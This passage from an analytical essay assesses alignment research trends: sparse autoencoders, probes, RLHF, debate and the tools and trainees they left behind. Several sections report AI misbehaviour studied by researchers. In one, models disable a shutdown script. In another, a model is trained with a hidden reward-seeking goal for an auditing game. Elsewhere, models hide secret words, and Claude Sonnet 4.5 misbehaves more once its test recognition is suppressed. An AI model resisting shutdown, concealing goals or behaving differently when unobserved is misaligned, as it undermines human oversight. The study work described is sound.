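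| Steering reliably changes behaviour | 2023 | Results for individual inputs | About a year | Under 15 full-time equivalents in 2023 | Useful for narrow jobs with checks |
| Debate lets a weak judge supervise a stronger system | 2018 | Experiments with model debaters | 6 years to the first good tests | A handful of groups | Open |
| RLHF trains models to do what people rate highly | 2017 | Comparisons on language models | 3–5 years | Few at first, about 1,000 by 2023 | Standard practice |
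| RLHF solves alignment | Never quite proposed | Reviews of its limits | 6 years or more | As above | Widely doubted |

Methods with more researchers were not consistently confirmed or ruled out faster. CCS had far fewer people than sparse autoencoders did at their peak, but researchers got an answer on it sooner, in at most a year compared with about eighteen months. RLHF had more people than all the other methods together, and the question of whether it is enough for alignment took longer than either. Debate had few researchers and a slow answer, but extra researchers in 2019 could not have tested debates between language models, because no model could hold one at the time.

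A precise claim seems to have helped more. The inventors of CCS had written down a formula and said that truth was among the few things likely to satisfy it, so a critic only had to find something else that did. The claim for steering was vaguer. Its developers had shown that it changed behaviour on average, but nobody had said how many failures on individual inputs would be too many. The 2024 study could therefore measure the failures but couldn't strictly refute the claim.

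Baselines also helped when people looked at them. The CCS paper contained the statistical technique that did nearly as well as CCS, and a probe with random weights needs no training. An obvious comparison for RLHF was the same model without it. Debate is the most informative of the four cases because it had both a good baseline from the start, the judge answering alone, and a precise claim backed by a theorem. These still didn't produce a quick answer without capable models.

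The methods also differ in how easily their claims can be tested. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a formula picks out truth. There is no such quick test for the claim that a method will let people supervise systems much smarter than they are, because those systems don't exist yet. Every experiment has to use a proxy task, and a favourable result only makes the claim somewhat more likely. By this reasoning, whether debate works would still be an open question even if a thousand people had worked on it.

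Additional researchers can still help. The critics of CCS worked separately and found different flaws: the strong random baseline, the twenty directions, the trouble with negation, and the dependence on balanced answers. One team might have missed several of them. Defenders of the booms can fairly cite this as successful parallel testing, but it involved a much smaller group than the one that formed around sparse autoencoders. The decisive proof was also short, and one person could have written it in January 2023. More researchers would have made this more likely, but could have saved at most eleven months.

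Four cases are too few to establish any of these explanations. If a coin toss decided whether each method had some irrelevant property, there would be a one in sixteen chance that the property belonged to both fast cases, CCS and steering, and neither slow one. With three such properties, the chance that at least one fit perfectly would be about 18%. Real explanations are easier to fit than coin tosses, because whoever applies them already knows the outcomes when deciding which claims were "clear" and which models were "capable".

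The dates also depend on what counts as the turning point. For CCS, the answer took three months if Roger's replication settled it and twelve if the proof did. The cases also share people, since Christiano worked on both RLHF and debate, and Google DeepMind researchers tested both CCS and debate. All four methods became well known, so the sample leaves out methods that a few people tried and dropped within weeks, which may have been the fastest to be ruled out. Finally, methods that are easy to test attract people who want quick results, so popular methods could get faster answers even if the extra researchers contributed nothing.

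## What tools, datasets and trained researchers did the booms leave behind?

The booms left working software, large collections of trained SAEs, benchmarks, datasets and many people with research experience. Researchers still use much of this in 2026. The SAE boom deserves little credit for the most widely useful tools, because they existed before it or had close substitutes. The tools that would not exist without the boom are useful mainly to people who work on SAEs. There is much less evidence about the people, because the clearest career figures cover researchers who trained before the boom began.

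| Output | What it does | Useful without the original method? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation libraries such as TransformerLens | Let researchers read and change a model's activations | Yes, for most work on model internals |
| SAELens | Trains and analyses SAEs | Hardly |
| Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 | Provide trained SAEs for Google's open models | Hardly, though people apply them to many questions |
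| Neuronpedia | Lets anyone browse SAE entries on a website | Increasingly |
| Circuit-tracing tools | Draw diagrams of how a model reached an answer | Hardly, since they rely on relatives of SAEs |
| SAEBench | Scores SAE designs | No |
| AxBench | Compares ways of steering a model | Yes |
| Models with planted goals or secrets | Give auditors a known answer to look for | Yes |
| Preference datasets and RLHF libraries | Supply people's ratings and the code to train on them | Yes |

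### How much credit does a boom deserve for a tool?

If an activation library saves each of 100 researchers two weeks a year, it saves about four researcher-years annually, or twelve over three years. The boom accounts for all twelve only if nobody else would have released a similar library in that time. If somebody would have released one six months later, the boom gave the field only an extra half-year of use, worth two researcher-years.

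The field may also have been able to get the library with less effort. If a funder could have paid an engineer to write it in a year without a boom, the library justifies at most one researcher-year of the boom's effort, however many people use it.

This reasoning can undervalue booms, because funders rarely know in advance which tools researchers will need. Software also improves when heavy users complain about it, so a commissioned library with ten users might have been much worse than one that a hundred people rely on.

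### A library that any research on internals would have needed

Nearly all work on model internals begins with running a prompt, saving the activations at some layer, and perhaps changing them before the model continues. Probing, steering and SAEs all depend on these steps, so a library that handles them is a good test of whether a tool should be credited to a boom.

In 2021, Anthropic had a private tool called Garçon for inspecting the internals of language models. Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released TransformerLens to the public in 2022, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes it as inspired by Garçon. Another public library, baukit, also appeared in 2022. The boom in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not cause any of these tools, because the first SAE papers came out in the autumn of 2023. The research listed in TransformerLens' *Gallery*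 includes work unrelated to SAEs, such as a 2023 paper on grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples later learns the general rule.

More libraries followed, and for many purposes they are interchangeable. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, compared their own library, NNsight, with TransformerLens, baukit and pyvene. They timed activation patching, a standard experiment that replaces some of a model's activations with others to see how the output changes. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a batch of 32 examples took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds with every library. TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load the model, while the others took 5 or 6. It was also nearly three times slower at patching on an older, smaller model. They concluded that researchers who run models on their own hardware should choose a library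 mainly for its convenience and features.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity without a specialized library, but it takes more code. In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a researcher switches on three neurons so that the model inverts the meaning of its answer, producing "lie" instead of "truth". This takes six lines of code in ordinary PyTorch, the general-purpose software in which most of these models run, and three in NNsight. The saving is much larger for a model that has to run across many machines, which was the main reason for building NNsight. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 still studied weak models, which scored below 40% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They blamed this partly on engineering obstacles. The US National Science Foundation funds the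 project, and the argument for it would have been much the same if nobody had trained an SAE.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote its own tools for JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch. The team was working mainly on SAEs at the time, but described the tools as "not specific to the SAE project". So at least one large group would have needed such software whatever method it was studying.

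The SAE boom therefore deserves almost no credit for the existence of activation libraries, though it may deserve some for their quality. TransformerLens originally rebuilt each family of models inside the library so the same experiment would run on all of them. Larson (2026) writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that adding new models was the biggest difficulty with this design, and that any departure from the original model could cause bugs. NNsight instead wrapped the original models. TransformerLens adopted that approach in April 2026 and now supports 48 architectures, compared with about two dozen model families at its previous major release.

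Having many users presumably exposed the faults of the old design sooner, and it also makes routine maintenance worthwhile. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes an update to a widely used collection of models that silently broke many interpretability experiments by changing the form in which some models returned activations. Dumas's library, a layer on top of NNsight, caught the fault on the first day because it checks each model on loading. Its built-in methods include steering and two ways of reading activations, but not SAEs.

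However, the necessary skills didn't have to come from the boom. Jonah Larson, the main maintainer of the TransformerLens library since February 2026, is a software engineer with ten years' experience who began contributing in the autumn of 2025. He is building a tool that uses Claude to draft the code for new models. If language models make such libraries easy to write, a library from 2022 will have been valuable mostly for the years before it became easy to replace.

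### Tools that SAE research needed

SAELens is a software library that could hardly have existed without SAEs. PyPI's *SAE Lens* describes tools for training SAEs, downloading trained ones and producing pages that show what activates each feature. The library was still under active development in early 2026, when SourcePulse's *SAELens* counted 22 proposed code changes in 30 days. Its rivals include dictionary-learning, Sparsify and Overcomplete. In 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* noted that SAE tools had overlapping functions. Some of this overlap was probably duplicated work, though comparing separate implementations also makes it easier to find bugs.

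The collections of trained SAEs saved other researchers more work. The original SAEs by Lieberum and colleagues are still available, and both of the main probing studies that reached negative conclusions about SAEs relied on them. Critics got their evidence sooner because someone else had already done the training. But the harmful-intent study took its main results from a single layer of one model, so it needed only a small part of the collection.

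Tracing a computation from layer to layer requires broad coverage, and Gemma Scope 2 provides more of it. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the release covers every layer of ten models, a base and a chat version at each of five sizes. It also includes transcoders, which are related to SAEs but learn to reproduce what one component of a network computes, so researchers can follow how its inputs lead to its outputs. Circuit-tracing tools combine transcoders into an attribution graph, a diagram of which entries influenced which others on the way to an answer. Google DeepMind recommends its SAEs for finding entries connected with a behaviour and its transcoders for building attribution graphs.

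Criticism of SAEs improved this release. The first collection was at a disadvantage on chat prompts, so the second includes versions adapted to the chat models. The team also changed the training to reduce feature absorption. A failed test can leave behind a better tool, but the improvement matters only if people have a good use for SAEs.

McDougall and colleagues say that the first Gemma Scope enabled research on why models hallucinate, on finding secret knowledge in a model, and on training safer models. This research goes beyond studying SAEs themselves but still depends on them. If a method that needs fewer resources answers the same questions equally well, Gemma Scope loses that part of its value. Each SAE is also trained for one model, so Google's next open models will need new ones, whereas an activation library can often support a new model with a small addition.

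Neuronpedia has moved further from its original purpose. It began as a place to browse what activates a model's neurons and, later, SAE entries. It now hosts Anthropic's *Jacobian Lens* as well as the demonstration of Gemma Scope 2. Judging by its name, *Jacobian Lens* is one of the "lens" methods that translate activations into words without an SAE. A website for examining model internals could outlast any particular method, but Neuronpedia would probably have had fewer visitors and much less content without the SAE boom.

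### What downloads can and cannot tell

Judging by downloads, SAELens has become far more popular since the middle of the boom. Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens* counted 2,577 downloads in a month shortly after the first release in 2024. DepScope's *sae-lens* (2026) counted 18,241 in one week at the start of May 2026, about thirty times the earlier rate. Google DeepMind's team had announced more than a year before that it was moving on, so the announcement didn't end interest in the tool.

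Many programs reinstall the packages they depend on every time somebody tests a change, and download counts usually include these automatic downloads, so 18,000 downloads do not mean 18,000 researchers. Counts can also vary widely from day to day. pepy.tech's *torchlens* (2026) lists 14,659 downloads in 30 days for TorchLens, another activation library, an average of nearly 500 a day, but the count for the latest day was 142.

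Reuse outside SAE research is even harder to measure. DepScope's *transformer-lens* (2026) reports 19,350 weekly downloads of TransformerLens, a tool for general work on activations, but installing SAELens normally installs TransformerLens too. If every SAELens download caused a TransformerLens download, SAELens would account for 94% of the total. The real share is probably lower, since a computer that already has a suitable copy doesn't need another. TransformerLens may therefore have anywhere from about a thousand to many thousands of weekly downloads unrelated to SAELens.

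Recording which methods appear in a random sample of papers that use TransformerLens would be a better measure. The grokking study and Dumas's choice of built-in methods show that there is some demand outside SAE research, but not how much.

### Benchmarks, practice models and preference data

SAEBench compares SAEs, so it will lose most of its value if people stop designing them. AxBench has better prospects because it can test any steering method, including a plain written instruction. Its first author, Zhengxuan Wu, had earlier led the work on pyvene and already worked on changing activations without SAEs. A benchmark for steering might well have appeared without the SAE boom, although SAEs gave it a prominent method to test.

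Models with planted secrets are useful to an even wider group. A researcher trains a model to pursue a hidden goal, or to deny knowing a secret word it has been taught, and then asks others to uncover the secret. The researcher knows the answer and can easily score their success, so these models are a fair test of any method, from SAEs to simple questioning.

Google DeepMind's team says that one of the simplest methods, the prefill attack, was the best at extracting secrets from models. The auditor writes the first few words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and lets the model continue, without needing to look at activations. Making a model with a secret doesn't require an SAE either, only further training on suitable text. But interpretability researchers had a strong motive to make these models, because they wanted to know whether their tools helped, so it's fair to credit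 the boom with some of the demand.

RLHF's most reusable product was data. In 2022 Anthropic released roughly 170,000 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers from a model. A year later, *Direct Preference Optimization* used this data in experiments on its new method, which trains a model on such comparisons without a separate model of the ratings. Researchers also study preference data itself, as in *What's In My Human Feedback?*.

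Open libraries such as Hugging Face's TRL made RLHF available to people outside the large companies, and TRL now supports many newer training methods. Early alignment work on RLHF deserves only part of the credit, because once ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022, every company with a chatbot had a commercial reason to write this code and collect ratings. The alignment researchers who worked on RLHF before then probably made the tools available some years sooner, and they should be credited with the value of having the tools in those years.

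### Where the trainees went

Defenders of booms often say that even a disappointing method trains people. In 2024, the mentoring programme MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds. Of the 72 who replied, 78% described their current work as alignment research. That included 49% who were working or interning on alignment or on control, which means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned, and 29% who were doing alignment research independently.

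Those 72 respondents were only 46% of the roughly 157 alumni. The share of all alumni who worked on alignment could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the nonrespondents did, to 90%, if all of them did. It is presumably somewhere in between, but people with good news are more likely to answer surveys.

In the published results, one respondent (1.4%) had gone to work on making AI more capable. MATS notes that two more alumni reported such work but replied too late to be included. Counting them would bring the total to three out of 74, or 4%. One of those three described the job as work on safety-boosting startups, so the category is loosely defined.

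The programmes in the survey ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Their participants had finished before the SAE boom began, so their careers are not evidence of what the boom did for its recruits. If anything, they are slight evidence against the defenders' argument, since a training programme could evidently bring people into alignment research without an SAE boom.

*Where do MATS alumni go?* reports a later survey, which collected 123 replies in the third quarter of 2025, with the 2024 and 2025 cohorts most heavily represented. The survey covers the boom, but its analysts warn that those who replied were disproportionately engaged and successful, and that alumni who credit the programme with a job are giving a personal opinion about cause and effect. Comparing SAE trainees with others would require following up everyone in a cohort and recording what each person first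 worked on.

The ARENA course provides further evidence of what training in a boom is worth. It had 33 in-person participants in its fourth iteration, 28 in its fifth and 27 in its sixth, which lasted about five weeks in autumn 2025. Participants' average enjoyment ratings were between 8.9 and 9.3 out of 10, but enjoyment is weak evidence of the course's effect on careers. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a grant of £245,895 for the programme. If all of it had been spent on the 33 people in the fourth iteration, each place would have cost about £7,500.

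A boom is an inefficient way to teach people to program experiments on neural networks. ARENA was already teaching mechanistic interpretability in its second iteration, before the SAE boom. Newcomers do learn things from a research project that they can't learn from a five-week course, such as how to choose a problem and when to give up on one. But they can learn those things on many topics, and a crowded topic may be a poor one for practising how to choose a problem.

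ARENA may also prolong the use of SAEs. Google DeepMind said the course would replace its exercises on the original Gemma Scope with exercises on the new one. Later cohorts will then enter the field knowing how to use SAEs, and some will presumably use them for that reason. This is a benefit if SAEs remain useful, but otherwise it is a small example of a past fashion influencing what people study next.

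### Do the skills transfer?

Some researchers have moved on from the methods that made their names. Hoagy Cunningham was first author on one of the two papers that started the SAE boom. By 2025 he was at Anthropic, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that Cunningham's recent work had shown that probes work on frontier models, even for detecting requests for help with serious bioweapons or cybercrime. Jack Lindsey worked at Anthropic in 2024 on crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that span several layers or models. A year later his team audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release and subtracted the direction for recognising tests from the model's activations. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF, then founded the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work, and later joined the US government's AI Safety Institute.

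These are well-known people, and a list of them leaves out anyone who trained SAEs for a year and then quit the field. Not all of them entered the field through the booms. Christiano was already working on alignment when he took up RLHF, and Tom Lieberum, first author on *Gemma Scope*, had earlier co-written the grokking paper with Nanda.

Google DeepMind's team claims more broadly that interpretability researchers have acquired skills and habits useful for many other safety problems. Its work since March 2025 gives this some support. The team has studied how to extract secrets from models, how to remove unwanted concepts during further training, and why a model might resist being shut down.

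The shutdown study shows both why the claim is attractive and where it is weak. A model had to solve a series of maths problems but would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. To find out whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was trying to preserve itself, the researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the model was "just really confused". In follow-up work by another group, some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every model's behaviour.

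The researchers found the answer by reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt, without examining any activations. They may have been unusually good at forming and testing hypotheses, a skill that is useful in interpretability research. But a careful researcher from almost any empirical field could have done the same. The study is better evidence that the team could change its methods than that SAE research had prepared it to do so.

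Lindsey's audit is a stronger example. More tests of the same kind would have had limited use on a model that recognised them, and his team's skill at finding and removing a direction came directly from work on internals. That skill need not have come from SAEs, however. Google DeepMind's team notes that SAEs, despite all the effort put into them, did no better than the simple pair of contrasting prompts.

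A proper test of the claim would give an unfamiliar safety problem to two groups of equally able people, one that had spent a year on SAEs and one that had spent it on probes, steering or model behaviour. No such test seems to exist. The known cases suggest that general experience with model internals is valuable, but they give little reason to think so many people had to get it from the same method.

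## What have sparse autoencoders proved useful for since the negative results?

SAEs have proved most useful for finding things researchers didn't know to look for. They have helped people uncover a model's hidden goal, form hypotheses about why some headlines attract more clicks, and notice habits that set one chatbot apart from others. Linear probes usually do better when researchers already know which concept they are looking for and can label examples of it. Google now uses probes to watch for misuse of its Gemini models. The attention probes gained from comparisons with SAEs may be the boom's most practical result.

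### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that one distinction explains most of the conflicting results. In the tests that SAEs failed, researchers started with a concept and wanted to detect it, work it into a model's answer or remove it. In the successful applications, they started with a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and wanted a concept as the answer. That concept can be a familiar one, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

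There are good reasons to expect this pattern. An SAE computes its coefficients from the activations, so the coefficients can't contain more information than the activations and usually contain less. With enough labels, a probe on the activations should therefore detect a known concept at least as well as the SAE. But a probe can't produce a list of candidate concepts, as an SAE can. Mistakes also do less harm in discovery. If an SAE entry for protests misses a third of the headlines about protests, a detector built on it will miss them too. A researcher who uses the entry only to form the hypothesis that protests attract readers, however, can label the headlines by other means and test the hypothesis without the SAE.

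Peng and Movva developed one of the two main successes they discuss, and they drew the distinction after the results were known. The distinction also has exceptions. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple baselines matched SAEs even at discovering spurious correlations and poor-quality data.

Some problems fit neither category, because researchers know the concept but can't label it. Marks gives the example of a model that might be reporting what it thinks is correct or what its user thinks is correct. The two look the same whenever the user is right, and on questions too hard for people, nobody can tell which label each example should get. Marks attributes about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to cases like this one. Another researcher replied that such cases would be rare if people put as much effort into collecting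 data as into interpretability. If Marks is right, most successes since 2025 have been in the less valuable part of the work.

### The auditing game

In early 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden goal of doing whatever it expected the scoring models used in RLHF to reward, including things they reward by mistake. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it. The team that failed could only talk to the model and had no access to its activations or training data.

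Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a team with an SAE won, and that its member in New York had finished before the people on the West Coast started work. The West Coast people formed a separate team, which did less well. This is an impressive result for SAEs, but four teams are too few to tell whether the SAE or one very fast researcher made the difference.

The result is weaker still because, as Marks pointed out, a search of the training data also worked well. The search matched passages by meaning rather than exact wording, and it worked because Anthropic's researchers had trained the model on documents describing the scoring mistakes. If a model acquired a goal by accident, its training data might contain no such documents, so SAEs could still have an advantage in a real audit, though the game didn't test this.

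In a simpler exercise that Nanda supervised, a model learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "smile", without the word ever appearing in its training examples. SAEs recovered the word a decent fraction of the time, but so did methods that used only the model's text.

### Generating hypotheses from text

The best measured success has little to do with AI safety. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, wanted to find out which features of a text predict some outcome, such as the number of clicks on a headline. Their method has three steps:

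1. Convert each headline into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and train an SAE on the embeddings.
2. Fit a regression that predicts clicks from the SAE's coefficients, with a penalty that leaves only a few entries in use.
3. Show a language model some headlines that activate each of these entries and some that don't, and ask it to describe the difference. The description is the hypothesis.

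The third step can go wrong, because an entry may predict clicks well while its description does not. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let S be the difference between the average outcome when a feature is present and when it is absent. Then

S(description) ≥ S(entry) − δ, where δ = (1 − m) / q

Here m measures how well the description matches the entry. It is either how often the entry is active when the described concept is present or how often the concept is present when the entry is active, whichever is lower. Similarly, q is the share of headlines where the entry is inactive or the share where the concept is absent, whichever is lower. Suppose an entry has an S of 0.30 and q is 0.95. If m is 0.9, δ is about 0.105, so the description must have an S of at least 0.195. If m is only 0.6, δ is about 0.42 and the formula guarantees nothing, so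 a vague description can have a low S even when the entry's S is high.

The researchers tried the method on headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, while none of the three baselines produced more than 24 that were. It was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely on language models throughout. Some findings were unsurprising, such as that reviewers who plan to return give higher ratings, but others were new, even on two datasets that researchers had already analysed in detail. All the findings are correlations, so rewriting a headline to express shock might not bring in more readers.

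In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to chatbots' answers. They ran the answers through a Llama model and recorded which entries of an existing SAE each one activated. Compared with nine other leading models, Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in a question 20 percentage points more often. The method found larger differences between models than prompting a language model did, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. In another test, the researchers hid ten artificial texts with odd combinations of features, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary texts. The SAE found the combinations, while a language model found them only for some orderings of the texts.

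This kind of analysis can help with safety when the text comes from a model or its training data. Jiang and colleagues found that specially formatted maths problems had taught the model Tulu-3 to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers. Peng and colleagues describe a study that used SAEs to find that people often preferred toxic answers in the ratings used for RLHF. Missing descriptions are a limitation, especially for auditors. The SAE that Jiang and colleagues used had 65,536 entries but only 61,521 descriptions, and they suggest this is because its developer, the startup Goodfire, had removed many of the harmful ones.

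Social scientists also use the method. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) cites several applications in their field, and *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can account for other variables when they select entries. These applications are useful, but few people would have funded alignment research to get them.

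### Tracing what a model computes

Anthropic's circuit-tracing work, which uses relatives of SAEs, stays closer to their original purpose. Peng and colleagues recount an example in which a model wrote a couplet that rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit". An entry for rabbits and another for words that rhyme with "it" were already active before the model began the second line, which suggests it had planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the activations. When the model added 36 and 59, one entry represented a sum of roughly 40 and 50, another represented a final digit of 5, and together they gave 95.

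A probe could have detected "rabbit" at that point, but only if somebody had thought to look for it, so circuit tracing is a good example of discovery. It is harder to say how complete the resulting explanations are. Garriga-Alonso says SAEs still account for only about 80% of the variation in activations. Anthropic's diagrams include an extra node for whatever the dictionary missed. If that node has a large effect on the answer, researchers know their explanation leaves out something important.

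### Claude Sonnet 4.5

At least one developer has also used SAEs in a pre-release audit. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a safety report published with the model in September 2025, has a section on investigating the model's internals. *Tim Hua's Shortform* says that SAE entries related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, became active more often over the later stages of training. The AI news site Transformer reports in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* that such entries responded to a set of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail.

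When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests, it talked much less about being tested, and its measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. Even then, the model was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

Accounts differ on what the researchers subtracted. Hua says that they steered along SAE directions. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that the steering direction came from a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". Both accounts could be right if Anthropic tried both methods, as Nanda's team implies when it says that SAEs did no better. In that case, SAEs helped to show how the model had changed during training, but a pair of prompts was enough to change its behaviour. The diagnosis also depended on SAEs less than it might seem, since the model often wrote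 that it thought it was being tested.

### Probes in production

Monitoring every conversation with a second language model can double the cost of running a chatbot, while a probe reuses activations that the chatbot has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has successfully deployed probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. The paper's experiments concerned requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell from legitimate questions about security.

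Simple probes had trouble with long inputs. Suppose a probe gives each token a score, with positive scores for harmful content, and averages the scores. Ten harmful tokens at +5 and ten harmless ones at −1 average +2, so the probe flags the prompt. If the same ten harmful tokens are in a document of 10,000 tokens, the average falls to about −0.99 and the probe does not flag it. One remedy is to average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest result, which is +5 however long the document is.

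The researchers' best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe's output when it was confident and sending the other 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though with wide error bars. But the probes did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts to get past them.

Part of this work came directly from the tests of SAEs. For those tests, Kantamneni and colleagues needed a strong baseline that could use a whole prompt. Kramár and colleagues credit them with introducing one, the attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. Google DeepMind's best hand-designed probe for Gemini builds on the attention probe. Joshua Engels, Arthur Conmy and Nanda worked on both the SAE tests and the Gemini probes.

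The SAE boom probably sped up this work rather than making it possible. Linear probes date from 2016, and companies had a financial reason to want cheap monitors. Other researchers were also getting good results. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports an average AUC above 0.91 on unfamiliar real-world data, comparable to that of medium-sized language models used as monitors.

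### Have newer methods replaced SAEs?

Newer work on what models represent includes successors and alternatives to SAEs. *Beyond SAEs* (October 2026) keeps the idea of a dictionary but returns to an older technique for using it, sparse coding. Sparse coding searches for the best few coefficients for each activation, whereas an SAE estimates them in one step.

Anthropic's natural-language autoencoders, which its researchers tested on models up to Claude Opus 4.6, use written descriptions instead of a dictionary. One copy of the language model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training and revealed, for example, what the model had inferred about a user's gender. But training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand,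 a weakness SAEs share.

### Do these uses repay the investment?

Nanda thinks the field focused too much on SAEs even by the standards of people who only wanted a tool for discovery, though those people should be much happier with the outcome than those who hoped SAEs would improve everything. He has continued to work on applications as a co-author of Jiang and colleagues' toolkit.

Garriga-Alonso thinks that finding the concepts a model uses is the only way to understand it fully, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far. He suggests several improvements, such as using earlier tokens to help choose which entries should be active, or continually adding entries and discarding those that don't help. Peng and colleagues make the less ambitious claim that existing SAEs already suit many questions in auditing, medicine and the social sciences, and they have much better evidence for it. Garriga-Alonso's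 argument relies on future improvements, and Nanda says such arguments are hard to falsify but could be true.

The uses found so far justify inventing SAEs and training good ones for other people to use, but not employing 50 to 100 full-time researchers, because most of the applications needed only one decent SAE and a small team. Movva and colleagues trained theirs with a design from 2014 and refinements from 2024, and Jiang and colleagues took theirs ready-made. The case for that many researchers would be much stronger if someone used an SAE to find a serious problem in a real model that probes, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning had all missed.

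## What research was neglected while attention was elsewhere?

The best-supported case of neglect is linear probes, where work was delayed by perhaps about a year because several of the people who later built good ones had spent 2024 on SAEs. The other cases are weaker. Work on decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations was held back more by the lack of a workable method than by a shortage of researchers. Research on models' written reasoning had to wait for models that reason at length in writing. Work on the theory of agency had declined years before the SAE boom, for other reasons.

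### Who would have done something else?

To estimate how much research the hype displaced, we need to know who would have worked on something else, what they would have chosen, and what would have come of it. If an experienced researcher spends a year training SAEs instead of working on lie detection, the field loses a year of lie detection research, minus whatever someone else does in her place. But suppose a student who would otherwise have worked at a bank sees Golden Gate Claude, joins a mentoring programme and trains SAEs. Alignment research loses none of his time, so even a mediocre paper from him is a gain.

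Each student still takes up some resources, though. Two hours of supervision a week is about 5% of a senior researcher's working year, so twenty such students take up a full year of senior researchers' time. If a student's grant comes from a fixed fund, someone else could have had the money, but if Google pays the salary, the company would probably not have given that money to another alignment group.

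The established researchers who took up SAEs would mostly have done other interpretability work. János Kramár, for example, worked on Gemma Scope and was later first author of the paper on Gemini's probes. A critic can't simply assign such people to a preferred agenda. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on".

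RLHF drew on a smaller and more senior group. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, says that by about 2018 Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each had a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work people can't check unaided. All three then worked on RLHF, and the essay argues that this engineering immediately diverged from their proposals. Several researchers who cared about alignment later joined OpenAI's WebGPT project, which let a model browse the internet, on the argument that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. According to the essay, ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code.

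None of the three was a newcomer, so that argument doesn't justify their move. But one of the proposals was debate, which nobody could test on language models until the models improved. The most likely loss is some years of theoretical work that might have prepared researchers for those tests.

*What just happened?* also gives a reason to distrust such estimates. The past or future could have gone in so many ways that people can nearly always find one in which their preferred research has a large effect. The essay makes this argument about alignment researchers who justified speeding up AI, but it applies equally to a critic who imagines that 50 people would have done well working on a neglected topic.

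### Probes

Too few people were working out how to use probes on long prompts, on realistic requests and against users who try to evade them, though the work needed neither new mathematics nor much money. Once people tried, results came quickly, and probes based on the attention probe were deployed in Gemini only about a year after it appeared.

This is good evidence of displacement because the same people did both kinds of work and switched when SAEs disappointed them. If Google DeepMind's team had run its harmful-intent comparison in early 2024 and drawn the same conclusion, it might have started working on better probes about a year earlier.

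Losing that year of probes probably mattered less than losing a year of them would today, because misuse monitors are valuable in proportion to the harm they prevent, and the models of 2024 were less useful to an attacker. Some of the delay was also necessary to learn which methods worked. The attention probe began as a baseline for SAEs, and researchers might have been slower to improve on the simple probe without SAEs to compare it against.

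### Decomposing weights

A network's weights are the numbers that training has fixed. Each layer multiplies its incoming activations by large matrices of them. An SAE describes the activations, but it doesn't show directly how the weights turn one set of activations into the next. Weight decomposition tries to show this by splitting each matrix W into many simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₘvₘᵀ

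For an activation x, each piece adds its direction u to the result, scaled by how far x lies along its direction v. If x is at right angles to v, the piece adds nothing and could be deleted for that input without changing the result. Training searches for pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

Deleting several supposedly unnecessary pieces at once can hide their effects. If two of them add +5 and −5 to the same number, deleting both leaves the answer unchanged, although deleting either one alone would shift it by 5. Unneeded pieces should therefore be removable in any combination. Researchers can't test every combination, so earlier versions of the method used random ones.

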